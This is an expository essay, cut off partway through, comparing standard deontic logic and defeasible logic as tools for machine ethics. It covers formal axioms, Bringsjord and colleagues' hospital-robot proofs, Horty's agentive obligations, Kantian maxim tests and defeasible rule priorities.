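# Deontic logic and defeasible logic for reasoning about obligations in machine morality

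## Obligation, incomplete knowledge and the two kinds of logic

Deontic logic deals with obligation, permission and prohibition. It has operators for "it is obligatory that", "it is permitted that" and "it is forbidden that", and rules that determine which conclusions follow from sentences containing them. Defeasible logic lets a reasoner draw provisional conclusions and withdraw them when contrary information arrives. Researchers who want machines to reason about right and wrong have used both.

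The field is called machine ethics, or machine morality. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) describe it as a combination of computer science and moral philosophy whose output ranges from theoretical essays to prototypes. They found 49 papers on 48 machines that had been built, or at least specified in enough detail to build. The main motive is practical. Machines now do part of the work of drivers, credit assessors, doctors and soldiers, and people who hand over such decisions want the machine to decide acceptably. Some researchers also hope to learn about ethics itself, since a moral theory has to become much more exact before anyone can program it.

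In the philosopher James Moor's scheme, which the survey sets out, an aircraft autopilot is an *implicit* ethical agent. Its engineers designed it to land passengers safely, but its software contains no ethics as such. An *explicit* ethical agent, the kind that matters here, has normative premises in its program and uses them to make decisions. Its designer has to write those premises in some language.

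English is a poor choice for writing a machine's rules because it can be ambiguous. The rule "the robot must not wake the patient unless she needs her medicine" could oblige the robot to wake her when the medicine is due, or only allow it to. A nurse would work out which from context, but a program needs the answer fixed in advance. Some designers take a "bottom-up" approach, letting the system learn from examples or from trial and error instead of writing rules. Those who work "top-down", from rules that people have stated, usually take their concept of a norm from deontic logic, according to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026).

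A formal language also lets a computer do the checking. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026), which adds obligations to a logic for describing how actions change the world, lists verification, consistency checking and reliable execution among the benefits for legal agreements. But Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that a proof that a machine meets its specification assumes that a correct specification already exists and that people accept it.

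### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Write O p for "it is obligatory that p", P p for "it is permitted that p" and F p for "it is forbidden that p". The letter p stands for any statement that can be true or false, such as "the robot gives the patient her medicine", and ¬ means "not". One operator is enough to define the other two. With O as the starting point:

- P p means ¬O¬p: p is permitted when its negation is not obligatory.
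- F p means O¬p: p is forbidden when its negation is obligatory.

A logician can also start from permission and define O p as ¬P¬p, which yields the same equivalences. Hilpinen and McNamara (2012), in *Deontic Logic*, trace them to fourteenth-century philosophers, who modelled these relations on necessity and possibility. Leibniz later made the comparison explicit by defining the permitted as what is possible for a good person to do and the obligatory as what is necessary for a good person to do.

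The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) illustrates the definitions with the example of someone who has borrowed a friend's car and is obligated to return it by noon. Not returning it by noon is therefore forbidden. Buying the friend dinner is *optional*, which means that neither doing it nor leaving it undone is obligatory. Optional is narrower than permitted, as von Wright (1956) shows with railway carriages in *Deontic Logic*, a reprint of the 1951 paper that founded the modern subject. In a smoking compartment, a passenger may smoke or refrain, whereas in a non-smoking compartment, refraining is both permitted and obligatory.

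In *Deontic Logic*, Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013) call it naive to define permission (P) simply as the absence of a prohibition. They report that deontic logicians now also work with explicit permissions and with permissions that make an exception to an existing obligation. For example, if a hospital's rules don't mention robots opening the drug cabinet, opening it is permitted under this definition, but a cautious designer would want the robot to treat the lack of a rule differently from a signed authorisation.

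### Standard deontic logic

The benchmark system is standard deontic logic (SDL), which logicians also call KD after its two characteristic axioms. It contains the whole of classical propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if". The arrow → is the "if … then" of that logic, which is false only when the first part is true and the second false. On top of this SDL has two axioms and two rules:

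- Axiom K: O(p → q) → (O p → O q). If it ought to be that q holds whenever p does, and p ought to hold, then q ought to hold.
- Axiom D: O p → ¬O¬p. If p is obligatory, its negation is not. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem, then O p is a theorem. Every truth of logic is obligatory.
- Modus ponens: from p and p → q, infer q.

K allows routine inferences from some obligations to others. Suppose a care robot ought to give a patient her medicine, and it ought to be the case that if the robot gives the medicine, it records the dose. Then, by K, the robot ought to record the dose. D rules out obligations both to do something and not to do it. By the definition of P, this is equivalent to saying that whatever is obligatory is permitted.

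Necessitation looks odd, because nobody has a duty to see to it that it either rains or does not rain. Von Wright rejected the idea in his own system because, he held, no logical argument forces anyone to accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the rule as a convenience that places SDL in a well-studied family of modal logics. Together with K, however, the rule extends obligation to everything that the obligatory state of affairs logically implies. If p logically implies q, then p → q is a theorem, so Necessitation gives O(p → q), and K turns this into O p → O q. A robot that ought to bring medicine and water therefore ought to bring water. That result is harmless, but the same step also produces several of SDL's well-known paradoxes.

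Logicians usually interpret these formulas using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. For each world w, a model specifies which worlds are *acceptable* from w, meaning those in which everything obligatory at w holds. O p is true at w when p holds in all the worlds acceptable from w, P p when p holds in at least one of them, and F p when p holds in none. The model must satisfy one condition, *seriality*, which means that every world has at least one world acceptable from it.

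Three worlds are enough for an illustration. Let m be "the patient gets her medicine" and l be "the bedside lamp is on", and let the same two worlds be acceptable from every world.

| World | m (medicine) | l (lamp on) | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1, the actual world | false | true | no |
| w2 | true | true | yes |
| w3 | true | false | yes |

At w1 the formula O m is true, since m holds in both w2 and w3. The lamp is optional because it is on in one acceptable world and off in the other, so P l and P¬l are both true and O l is false. D holds because if O m and O¬m were both true at w1, the patient would both get and not get her medicine in w2, which is impossible. This argument depends on seriality, because if there were no acceptable worlds, every statement would trivially hold in all of them and everything would be obligatory.

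O m is true at w1, but m is false there. The inference "O p, therefore p" fails in this model, as it must in any usable logic of obligation, since people and machines do not always do what they ought. "Necessarily p, therefore p" is valid, because necessity covers every world that is possible from the standpoint of the actual one, and the actual world is itself possible. Here the actual world is w1, where the patient goes without her medicine, so it is not necessary that she gets it. The relation behind necessity is *reflexive*, meaning that each world stands in it to itself. If the acceptability relation were also reflexive, every world would be acceptable by its own standards, and wrongdoing would be logically impossible.

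The reverse inference, "p, therefore P p", fails for the same reason. At w1 the patient does not have her medicine, which is not permitted. Von Wright held more generally that someone's performing an act implies nothing about whether it is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. SDL can therefore represent a *violation*, in which an obligation is in force but unfulfilled, as O m and ¬m without contradiction.

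Two refinements of this picture are common. The first concerns truth, because the semantics makes "O p" true or false, though a command such as "give her the medicine!" is neither. Broersen and colleagues explain that the mainstream response is to read O p as a description of what some body of norms requires, which can be true or false. The second refinement ranks the worlds from better to worse and counts the best ones as acceptable. For unconditional obligations this yields SDL again, but the ranking is useful for conditional obligations, such as "if the dose is late, the robot ought to call a nurse", written O(p | q). Logicians usually evaluate these by looking at the best worlds among those in which the condition q is true, even if better worlds exist in which it is false.

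The first formal system of deontic logic, which the Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published in 1926, failed because it equated "ought" with "is". In 1939 Karl Menger showed that its axioms make O p equivalent to p, so that O can be inserted or deleted anywhere, a result that almost all later deontic logicians have found unacceptable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mally's Deontic Logic* (2002). Mally had noticed some of the strange theorems himself and defended them as a theory of "correct willing", that is, willing in accordance with the facts. Von Wright made a new start in 1951 by comparing deontic concepts with possibility and necessity. He took permission as his basic notion and applied it to kinds of act, such as theft or smoking, whereas SDL applies its operator to statements. Possible-worlds semantics followed in the late 1950s and the 1960s. Computer scientists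 later took up deontic logic to describe systems of interacting autonomous programs, and they wanted logics that handle violations and conflicts better than SDL does. Broersen and colleagues call the "standard" in its name a misnomer, since the field no longer treats it as the standard. Logicians still define other systems by contrast with it.

### Deontic logic and deontology

Deontic logic is a formal tool that does not presuppose deontology, the moral theory with a similar name. Both names come from the Greek *déon*, "what is binding", and Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, used "deontology" for the science of morality in general. Today, a deontologist judges an act by whether it accords with moral rules or duties, while a consequentialist judges it by its outcomes. SDL is compatible with both views, because its semantics starts from a set of acceptable worlds and leaves open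 what makes them acceptable. A utilitarian can choose the worlds with the most well-being, a Kantian can choose those in which nobody breaks a duty, and both can then reason with K and D.

Recent work formalizes both Kantian and consequentialist reasoning about obligation. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) develops a logic for Kant's Formula of Universal Law, the test of whether one could will that everyone act on the same principle. Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, defines an agent's obligations as the available actions with the highest expected "deontic value", which combines how desirable the outcomes are with how likely they are. This definition has the structure of a consequentialist calculation, but the result is still a deontic logic. Tolmeijer and colleagues also separate deontological ethics from deontic logic in their survey. They list deontological ethics in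 their classification of moral theories, with 15 systems under it and nine under consequentialism, and deontic logic in a separate classification of technologies.

Some techniques do lean toward a moral theory, which makes the confusion more tempting. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) observes that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards, tends to fit a consequentialist account when designers attach those rewards to outcomes. SDL has slighter leanings. Its axiom D rules out genuine moral dilemmas, which some philosophers believe exist, and its three operators cannot distinguish an act beyond the call of duty from a morally indifferent one. For example, SDL classes both buying the friend dinner and switching on a lamp as optional.

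### Conclusions that a reasoner can withdraw

Like classical logic, SDL is *monotonic*, which means that new premises can add conclusions but never remove any. The legal theorist Giovanni Sartor defines an inference method as monotonic when every conclusion that follows from a set of premises S1 also follows from any set S2 that includes S1. If Cn(S) stands for everything that follows from S, then S1 ⊆ S2 guarantees Cn(S1) ⊆ Cn(S2). In a *nonmonotonic* method, a conclusion that follows from S1 may not follow from S2.

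Sartor's example of a pet dog shows why defeasible logic is useful. A courier has to walk up a garden path past a dog called Fido. Fido is a pet and pet dogs are presumably not aggressive, so the courier concludes that Fido is presumably not aggressive and sets off. Then a neighbour calls out that Fido bit the postman last week. The courier still believes that Fido is a pet and that pet dogs are usually harmless, but she no longer concludes that Fido is presumably not aggressive.

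Deduction does not allow that move, because anyone who accepts the premises of a valid deduction must accept its conclusion. If a courier limited to deduction adopted the premise that *all* pet dogs are harmless, the neighbour's news would lead her to a contradiction, from which classical logic derives any statement. She could instead adopt the guarded premise that pet dogs are harmless if nobody has trained them to attack, if they are not ill, if they are not protecting puppies, and so on. She would then have to establish every condition before acting, and with incomplete knowledge she could not do this and still deliver her parcels. Reasoning by default lets her act on what she knows and on the *absence* of contrary information, although she will sometimes be wrong.

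Defeasible logic is one of several nonmonotonic logics. It uses strict rules, defeasible rules, "defeaters" that can only block a conclusion, and a priority relation that determines which rule prevails.

Legal and moral rules often work like the rule about dogs. In another of Sartor's examples, anyone who drives through the city centre at more than 50 km per hour is subject to a €100 fine, but a driver rushing someone to hospital in an emergency may escape it. If the emergency lifts the duty to keep to the limit, rather than merely excusing a breach of it, the case is an *exception*, in which an obligation that usually holds is not in force. A driver who speeds for fun commits a violation, because the obligation is still in force.

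Each logic handles one of these drivers well. SDL can represent the joyrider, because "he ought to keep to the limit" and "he does not keep to the limit" are consistent. It has more difficulty with the hospital run, because once the premises yield the obligation to keep to the limit, no further premise about a passenger can remove it. Defeasible logic can withdraw that conclusion, but in its basic form it has no operator to separate what ought to be from what is. The fact that the joyrider is speeding therefore overrides the bare rule "drivers in the city centre presumably keep to the limit", and nothing in the result marks the speeding as wrong.

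### Rivals, layers or substitutes

Deontic operators are part of a conclusion's content and express what ought to be. Monotonicity concerns how conclusions follow from premises, and in a nonmonotonic logic new information can overturn a conclusion. A logic can have deontic operators, nonmonotonic inference, both, or neither, as in classical logic. Standard deontic logic (SDL) adds the operators to classical logic and remains monotonic. Basic defeasible logic can withdraw conclusions but has no deontic operators. Defeasible deontic logic has both features, since its rules for deriving obligations can themselves be defeated. The two approaches are therefore compatible. Tolmeijer and colleagues list them side by side, describing deontic logic as "inherently suited" to moral propositions and non-monotonic logic as suited to revising conclusions.

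The dispute arises because each kind of logic can be used to attempt the other's task. A deontic logician can try to capture exceptions with conditional obligations and a ranking of worlds, leaving the inference rules monotonic. A programmer can write "bring the medicine" as a goal that defeasible rules support or block, and never use an operator for "ought". There is a precedent in logic for doing without the operator. Stig Kanger and Alan Ross Anderson independently found that O p can be defined as □(d → p), where □ means "necessarily" and d means "all normative demands are met". With one added axiom, that it is possible for all demands to be met, this definition gives exactly the theorems of SDL. But d now carries the normative meaning that O had, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that the definition is circular as an analysis of obligation.

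The remaining possibility is that defeasible rules determine which obligations are in force and deontic principles determine what follows from them. These parts may not fit together, and in 2013 Broersen and colleagues still considered it an open question whether the tools of nonmonotonic reasoning suit obligations and permissions at all. When new evidence shows that a belief about Fido is mistaken, the belief is discarded entirely. But someone who breaks a promise to save a life may have done the right thing and still owe an apology, so an obligation overridden by a stronger one may need different treatment from a conclusion that turned out to be false. The two kinds of logic may therefore compete to do the same job, form layers of one system, or be interchangeable, so that a designer needs only one. The answer depends on how each handles broken obligations, exceptions, conflicts and ignorance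 of the facts.

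## The case for a dedicated logic of obligation

Tolmeijer and colleagues say that deontic logic is inherently suited to moral propositions, but they offer little argument beyond observing that it was designed to express norms. Only five of the 48 machines in the survey use deontic logic, while 18 use some kind of rule-based system. Tolmeijer and colleagues themselves ask researchers to give technical reasons for matching a technology with a kind of ethics, instead of choosing the technology they know best.

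Defenders of deontic logic can offer four reasons for using it. It can express obligations that machines or people violate, which an operator for necessity cannot. Its vocabulary covers permission and prohibition as well as obligation. It leaves the choice of moral theory to its users, and people can inspect the proofs of its conclusions.

### Violable norms and a shared vocabulary

A self-driving car "must" stop at a stop sign. Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, considers an engineer who formalizes this "must" with the necessity operator. The sentence then means that the car stops at the sign in every possible world. But the car might drive through because its brakes fail or because stopping is clearly unsafe. The engineer's sentence would then be false, and the car would not have broken a norm. If the engineer uses the obligation operator O instead,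 the norm still holds when the car drives through, and a program monitoring the car can report a violation.

Shea-Blymyer mistakenly classifies SDL as an S5 logic. If it were, this argument would fail, because S5 is a strong logic of necessity with a reflexive accessibility relation, which would make violations impossible. SDL is the weaker system KD, which does not require reflexivity.

The shared vocabulary matters because a robot has to know what it must do, what it may do and what it must not do. *NAEL* (2025), a design for an ethical agent, applies O, P and F to statements about possible actions. It also adopts axiom D, which exposes the contradiction if a rulebook both obliges and forbids the agent to open a door. A programmer who kept duties and prohibitions in two unconnected lists would have to write that check separately.

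*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) describes deontic approaches as highly expressive but notes that they only classify actions as permitted, forbidden or obligatory. A controller that steers a car continuously also needs a measure of how close it is to breaching a norm. *Mechanical Conscience* therefore converts each norm into a numerical degree of compliance. It presents this measure as a companion to deontic logic, since the norms can still come from a deontic specification.

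### Neutrality and proof

The other two reasons are central to *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006). In it, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello express no preference among moral theories and want to provide technology that serves whichever one the overseers prefer. A hospital could mix theories, using a utilitarian code for painkiller doses and a deontological one for mercy killing.

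Bringsjord and colleagues base their argument for proof on two ways of coming to trust software. Engineers can test a program and extrapolate from its successes, but it can pass every trial and still fail the next time. Alternatively, they can prove that it will behave as expected. Bringsjord and colleagues want a proof for any robot with the power to end a human life, and they want people to be able to follow it. They therefore choose natural deduction, in which the reasoner makes a supposition and works out its consequences, much as a mathematician would. Many automated provers instead use resolution, whose proofs only specialists can read. They add that ethicists already work by stating principles and drawing inferences from them, so a formal code stays close to the material it formalises.

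These two reasons are weaker than they look as a case for *deontic* logic. The argument about trust favours proof over testing, but other logics have proofs too. Bringsjord and colleagues had already applied their method to an epistemic logic, a logic of knowledge. A general-purpose rule language can also express utilitarian or Kantian rules. Deontic logic differs in how it treats violation and in its built-in links between obligation, permission and prohibition.

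### Doing only what is provably permissible

Bringsjord and colleagues propose that robots perform a meaningful action only if they can prove it permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans. Human overseers pick an ethical code, normally written in English, and logicians translate it into formulas. They add general truths about time, events and actions, and particular facts such as a hospital's floor plan. The robots must also perform all the relevant actions that are obligatory, subject to ties and conflicts. If the automated methods reach no verdict, the robot stops acting and consults humans.

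This rule is much stricter than "do nothing forbidden". Since P p means ¬O¬p, a robot must prove that it has no obligation to leave a bedside lamp off before it may switch the lamp on. If the code forbids ending life support but does not mention lamps, the robot cannot prove this, so it may not switch on the lamp. The code therefore has to classify every action, and Bringsjord and colleagues accept that a real hospital code would do so. Suspending action is not always safe. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that a decision not to act also has a moral dimension, as in passive euthanasia. If a robot stops to consult its overseers while a patient is in severe pain, the delay may itself breach the code.

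Their worked example is set in a hospital in 2020, then 14 years away. Robot R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support but expected to recover. Robot R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but needs a very expensive drug for extreme pain. R1 could cause harm by ending H1's life support without authorisation, to obtain organs for five people who will otherwise soon die. R2 could cause harm by delaying H2's pain medication to save the hospital money.

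Bringsjord and colleagues rank the four possible outcomes. In the best one, H1 stays on life support and H2 gets the medication on time. In the second-best, only the medication is delayed; in the third, only the life support ends; and in the worst, both harms occur. They then compare four candidate codes by assuming each in turn and checking whether the best outcome provably follows.

| Code | What it requires | Does the best outcome follow? |
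|---|---|---|
| Harsh | R1 ought to end H1's life support | no |
| Benevolent | R2 ought not to delay H2's medication | no |
| Extended harsh | The harsh code, and R2 ought to delay the medication | no |
| Extended benevolent | The benevolent code, and R1 ought not to end the life support | yes |

The successful proof is short:

1. Suppose that the extended benevolent code is in force. It includes the benevolent code, so R2 ought to see to it that the medication is not delayed.
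2. The extension adds that R1 ought to see to it that the life support does not end.
3. The robots do what they ought to do, so neither harm occurs.
4. By the description of the outcomes, this is the best one.

A "no" in the table can mean either that a code rules out the best outcome or that it allows the outcome without guaranteeing it. Both harsh codes rule it out, because under them R1 ends the life support. The benevolent code allows it but does not guarantee it, because it places no requirement on R1. Bringsjord and colleagues conclude that the best result is obtainable only under the extended benevolent code, but their query shows only that no other code on the list guarantees it.

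The moral verdict comes from the ranking, which people wrote. The prover looks for a code that guarantees the outcome they ranked highest. A utilitarian who counted the five people waiting for organs might rank the outcomes differently, and the prover would then look for a code to match. The method can be applied to either ranking, but it doesn't help the overseers choose between them.

The example also contains a slip. In the formula for the extended harsh code, R2 is the robot that ought to delay the medication, which fits the story, but the English version beneath it has R1 instead. A theorem prover could not catch this discrepancy because it works only on the formulas, so a proof gives no assurance that a formula matches the English rule the overseers approved.

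### Agents who see to it that something happens

For the hospital, Bringsjord and colleagues use a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty, which has operators for "agent α sees to it that p" and "α ought to see to it that p". They do not use SDL because SDL cannot represent agents or their actions. In SDL, "It ought to be the case that H2 gets the medication" does not determine which robot has the duty.

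In the semantics Shea-Blymyer sets out, time is a tree of moments that branches towards the future, and a *history* is one complete path through the tree. An agent's action narrows down the histories that can still come about, and the agent sees to it that p if p holds in every history that remains. To define obligation, the model assigns each history a value. One action *dominates* another if its results are at least as good whatever the other agents do, and it *strictly dominates* the other if the second does not also dominate the first. An action is optimal if no other action strictly dominates it. An agent ought to see to it that p when all of its optimal actions guarantee p.

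Suppose a robot can bring a patient her medicine or leave the task to a nurse. The nurse will do it if she stays on the ward, but someone may call her away. A history has the value 10 if the patient gets her medicine and 0 otherwise.

| | Nurse stays | Nurse leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Robot brings the medicine | 10 | 10 |
| Robot leaves it to the nurse | 10 | 0 |

Bringing the medicine is at least as good in both columns and better in one, so it is the only optimal action. It guarantees that the patient gets her medicine, so the robot ought to see to it that she gets it. If the robot leaves the task to the nurse and she stays, the patient still gets her medicine, but the robot has not seen to it.

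Adding an agent to SDL's operator would not be enough. Bringsjord and colleagues insist that "α ought to see to it that p" does not mean "it ought to be the case that α sees to it that p". The two differ when an action is a gamble. Suppose a robot can give a patient either an untested drug, which will cure her (value 10) or kill her (0), or the standard treatment, which will keep her stable (5). In the best possible future, the robot gives the drug and it works. If only the best futures count as acceptable, it ought to be the case that the robot gives the drug. In Horty's logic, neither treatment dominates the other, so both are optimal and the robot is not obligated to give the drug.

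The logic uses values, and Shea-Blymyer calls it Dominance Act Utilitarianism, but it is arguably still neutral. The numbers can represent any ranking of futures, including one that puts every future containing a breach of duty at the bottom. Bringsjord and colleagues also program only the axioms and inference rules, so the robot does not calculate with values.

Even so, the model has one ranking for all agents, and some deontologists would object to that. They hold that R1 must not kill one patient even to stop R2 from killing two, and that the same applies to R2. To reflect both duties, the ranking must treat two killings by R2 as better than one by R1, and two killings by R1 as better than one by R2. If two killings by either robot are also worse than one by the same robot, no single ranking can meet all these requirements, because they form a circle.

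### Robots that never break an obligation

Step 3 of the hospital proof, which moves from what the robots ought to do to what they do, assumes that robots fulfill "stringent" obligations. If a robot ought to see to it that it *ought* to see to it that p, then it does see to it that p. In Bringsjord and colleagues' example, someone may simply have an obligation to arrive at a meeting on time, but that obligation is more demanding if they are also obligated to see to it that they have it.

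The four codes contain only single obligations, so the assumption, which needs a doubled form, does not apply to them as written. In Horty's semantics, however, the doubled form follows from the single one. Whether R1 has an obligation at a given moment depends on which of its actions are optimal, and this is the same in every history that passes through that moment. If R1 has an obligation, any action it takes therefore guarantees that it has the obligation, so R1 ought to see to it that it has the obligation. But the same reasoning applies to every obligation, so the distinction between ordinary and stringent obligations disappears, and the assumption amounts to saying that the robots do everything they ought to do.

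Engineers may reasonably aim for that. But using it as a premise restores the inference from "ought" to "is", which the stop sign example showed to be unreliable. If R2's infusion pump jams, the premise is false and the proof no longer guarantees anything about H2's medication. The guarantee covers the robots' reasoning about the code, but their motors and sensors need other methods.

Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in their conclusion. Robots will work with people, some of whom will fail to meet their obligations, and the scheme makes no provision for what a robot should do next. They cite Chisholm's paradox, in which an ordinary story about a broken duty leads to a contradiction in SDL, and report that they are trying to adapt logics that avoid it. This is an awkward gap, since the most distinctive argument for deontic logic was that it can represent violations.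 SDL can do this, but a robot also has to work out how it ought to respond to them.

Bringsjord and colleagues also admit that proofs in such expressive logics can be slow, although they expected a hospital's code and background facts to total no more than about four million formulas, which they thought theorem provers could handle. They concede that the method cannot work in situations for which people cannot formulate a code, and they advise against deploying robots in those situations when lives are at stake.

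### Kantian tests on maxims

Kant's ethics is a good test of neutrality because it judges *maxims*, each of which combines an action with the agent's purpose, rather than judging actions by the value of their outcomes. Powers (2005) argues in *Deontological Machine Ethics* that theories of this kind look promising for machines because their judgments have a computational structure. On one formal reading of the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme moral principle, a machine checks whether a maxim is consistent and classifies the action as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. Powers worries that such a test may be vacuous, forbidding only obviously contradictory maxims.

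*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* addresses this worry by adding facts about the world. In its logic, For(A, B) means "I will do A in order to achieve B", and the deontic operators apply to this whole expression. The operators are related in the usual way, so doing A for B is obligatory when *not* doing A for B is impermissible. To test a maxim, the machine adds the assumption that the agent wills a world in which everyone acts on it and wills to act on it herself in that world. If a contradiction follows, the maxim is impermissible.

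In the main example, Karli wants to get money for travel by promising Jan that she will repay a loan, which she does not intend to do. The machine's premises are that at least one other person wants travel money, that a promise brings in money only if the other person believes it, and that people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. In a world where everyone who wants travel money makes false promises, nobody believes them, so Karli's promise would not get her the money. But by acting on her maxim, she takes the promise to be a means of getting it. She therefore wills that the promise both is and is not a means to her end, and this contradiction follows without a premise that lying is wrong.

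A similar proof rules out murdering a rival candidate to secure a job, since Karli could not hold the job securely if everyone did this. Including the purpose also separates cases that a rule against harm would treat alike. Cutting someone to kill her fails the test, but a surgeon's cutting a willing patient to save her life passes, because surgery would still save lives if every surgeon did the same. A code that prohibited harm would need an explicit exception for surgery.

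Attaching operators to maxims also produces some odd results. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* proves that never helping anyone, in order to have leisure time, is impermissible, because everyone needs help at some point to stay alive. It then derives that Karli must help someone. But the definition of obligation negates only the action and keeps the purpose, so the formula means that she must help someone *in order to have leisure time*, which does not seem to be the duty to help others that Kant had in mind.

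The test also depends heavily on which facts the machine has been given. Without the fact that false promises destroy trust, it finds no contradiction and classifies Karli's maxim as permissible. Adding that fact removes the permission, so the inference is nonmonotonic, even though the system is meant to derive obligations and prohibitions. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* also adopts a default that whatever the machine cannot prove permissible is impermissible. This default gives no protection against missing facts, because under the test the absence of a contradiction is enough to establish permission.

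Powers (2006) had already raised the possibility that inference in a Kantian machine would be nonmonotonic. *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* distinguishes three views of how the categorical imperative works: as a plain consistency check with straightforward deductions, as commonsense reasoning in a nonmonotonic logic, or as something like revising a set of beliefs so that it stays coherent. The false-promise proof shows why the plain check may not be enough. It assumes that a single false promise anywhere destroys trust everywhere, which is untrue. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* concedes that promising survives occasional breaches, which "all" and "some" cannot express. The paper leaves this to future work, along with the problem of how to describe an action. For example, the murder may pass the test if it is described to the machine as "destroying a collection of cells".

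### Choosing among deontic logics

Someone who accepts the case for a dedicated logic still has to choose one. The hospital robots use Horty's logic, the Kantian machine uses operators on maxims, and Singh's earlier Kantian formalisation (2022) used a logic of conditional obligation. New systems keep appearing. Cignarale bases one on a logic of how actions change what agents know, and presents it as the first to derive obligations in this way. A critic can fairly ask how deontic logic can be the natural choice for moral reasoning when its specialists disagree about which deontic logic to use.

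Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, in *A Deontic Logic Reasoning Infrastructure*, see no consensus on the best deontic logic, expect none for a long time and think the answer may depend on the application. They therefore make the candidates easy to compare by translating each one into *higher-order logic*, a very expressive general logic that can make statements about functions and properties as well as individual things. Theorem provers for higher-order logic can then search for proofs in any of the candidates, and model finders can search for counterexamples.

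The translation of SDL, for example, copies its possible-worlds semantics. A statement becomes a function that returns "true" or "false" for each world, and O turns one such function into another. Seriality, the condition behind axiom D, is on a separate line, so a researcher who doubts D can delete it and run the same queries again. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), which develops the approach into a framework called LogiKEy, acknowledges that the first translation of a deontic logic is far from straightforward. Once that translation exists, small changes and their effects are much easier to examine.

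Benzmüller and colleagues formalize a case from European data protection law in two logics. A company must process personal data lawfully. If it has processed data unlawfully, it must erase the data. A separate agreement obliges it to keep data that it has processed lawfully. The company has processed some data unlawfully. The version in standard deontic logic is inconsistent, so every statement follows from it, including an obligation to kill the boss. The version in Carmo and Jones's conditional logic is consistent and yields the obligation to erase the data.

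So does *input/output logic*, which Benzmüller and colleagues prefer. It represents each norm as a pair, "if a then b", and computes which obligations a given set of facts triggers. The automated provers confirmed the duty to erase within milliseconds, and a model finder produced counterexamples to two conclusions that should not follow. The encoding of input/output logic was only approximate, however. In *Discursive Input/Output Logic*, Farjami (2020) later assembled a larger collection of encoded systems, including SDL, with proofs that the translation is faithful for several of them.

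This is a good reply to the objection that disagreement makes deontic logic unusable. The data protection case counts against SDL, and any researcher with the software can check the result. It doesn't help choose between the two remaining candidates, because both give the intended answer. More cases might, but someone has to decide which conclusions are intended in each, and lawyers or ethicists may disagree about that too.

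The method also changes what "dedicated" means, because higher-order logic has no built-in operator for obligation and its users define one themselves. Bringsjord and colleagues similarly explain that the hospital proof can be checked by writing "ought" as an ordinary function that a standard first-order prover can handle. A machine can therefore reason about obligation with general-purpose tools if its designers define "ought" in a way that keeps it distinct from "is".

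## The case for defeasible logic

Bringsjord and colleagues' hospital robots can act only under a code that already classifies every action. Supporters of defeasible logic doubt that anyone can write such a code for ordinary moral life, because they see moral rules as generalisations about normal cases, with exceptions that nobody can fully list in advance. For example, a promise to be on time for lunch doesn't bind someone who would have to drive past an injured cyclist to keep it, and adding that exception to the rule "Keep your promises" would still leave out others. They conclude that a moral machine should use defeasible logic.

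Sartor borrows an argument from the philosopher John Pollock that any reasoner with limited resources must reason defeasibly. It has to form beliefs before it has a complete picture of its surroundings, and it must be able to take account of whatever it observes later.

When a rule gives an unacceptable result, people can treat it as a universal law that the bad case has refuted and replace it, or they can keep it unchanged and limit its application in that case on some separate ground. Sartor points out that keeping the rule makes shared bodies of norms more stable, since drivers need not learn a new speed limit each time a court recognises another kind of emergency. This approach also requires fewer rules, since a code with a separate rule for every combination of ten yes-or-no facts would need 1,024 of them. Sartor cites the complexity theorist John Holland, who recommended a "default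 hierarchy", in which general rules cover common situations and people can add more specific rules for exceptions as they gain experience.

### Facts, rules and priorities

Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, in *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*, build a defeasible theory from five components:

- *Facts* are indisputable statements, such as "Tweety is an emu".
- *Strict rules*, written with →, carry certainty from premises to conclusion: "emus are birds".
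- *Defeasible rules*, written with ⇒, support a conclusion unless there is good enough evidence against it: "birds typically fly".
- *Defeaters*, written with ⤳, can only block a conclusion. "A heavy animal might not be able to fly" can stop a reasoner from concluding that a heavy bird flies, but it cannot establish that the bird does not fly.
- *Priorities*, written with >, rank one rule above another.

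Suppose we have two defeasible rules: birds fly, and birds with broken wings do not. Without a priority between them, we can't conclude whether a bird with a broken wing flies. If the broken-wing rule ranks higher, the bird presumably does not fly. Priorities only affect pairs of rules with directly opposite conclusions, p and ¬p, which causes trouble in the medical example below.

Defeasible logic has two grades of conclusion. A statement p is *definitely provable*, written +Δp, if it is a fact or follows from facts by strict rules alone. It is *defeasibly provable*, written +∂p, if it is definitely provable or meets three conditions. −Δp and −∂p mean that the reasoner has shown that p is not provable in the corresponding sense. The symbol ∼p stands for the opposite of p.

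1. An applicable rule supports p. That is, there is a strict or defeasible rule r with the conclusion p, and +∂a holds for every premise a of r.
2. The opposite is not certain: −Δ∼p.
3. Every attack on p fails. For each rule s with the conclusion ∼p, including defeaters, either s is inapplicable, because −∂a holds for some premise a of s, or an applicable strict or defeasible rule t with the conclusion p is stronger, so that t > s.

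*A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning*, by Dennis and Perea del Olmo, illustrates the system with a whale called Charly. The example includes the fact that Charly is a whale and the strict rule that whales are mammals. The defeasible rule r1 is that mammals generally live on dry land. The defeater r2 is that whales do not, and it takes priority over r1 (r2 > r1).

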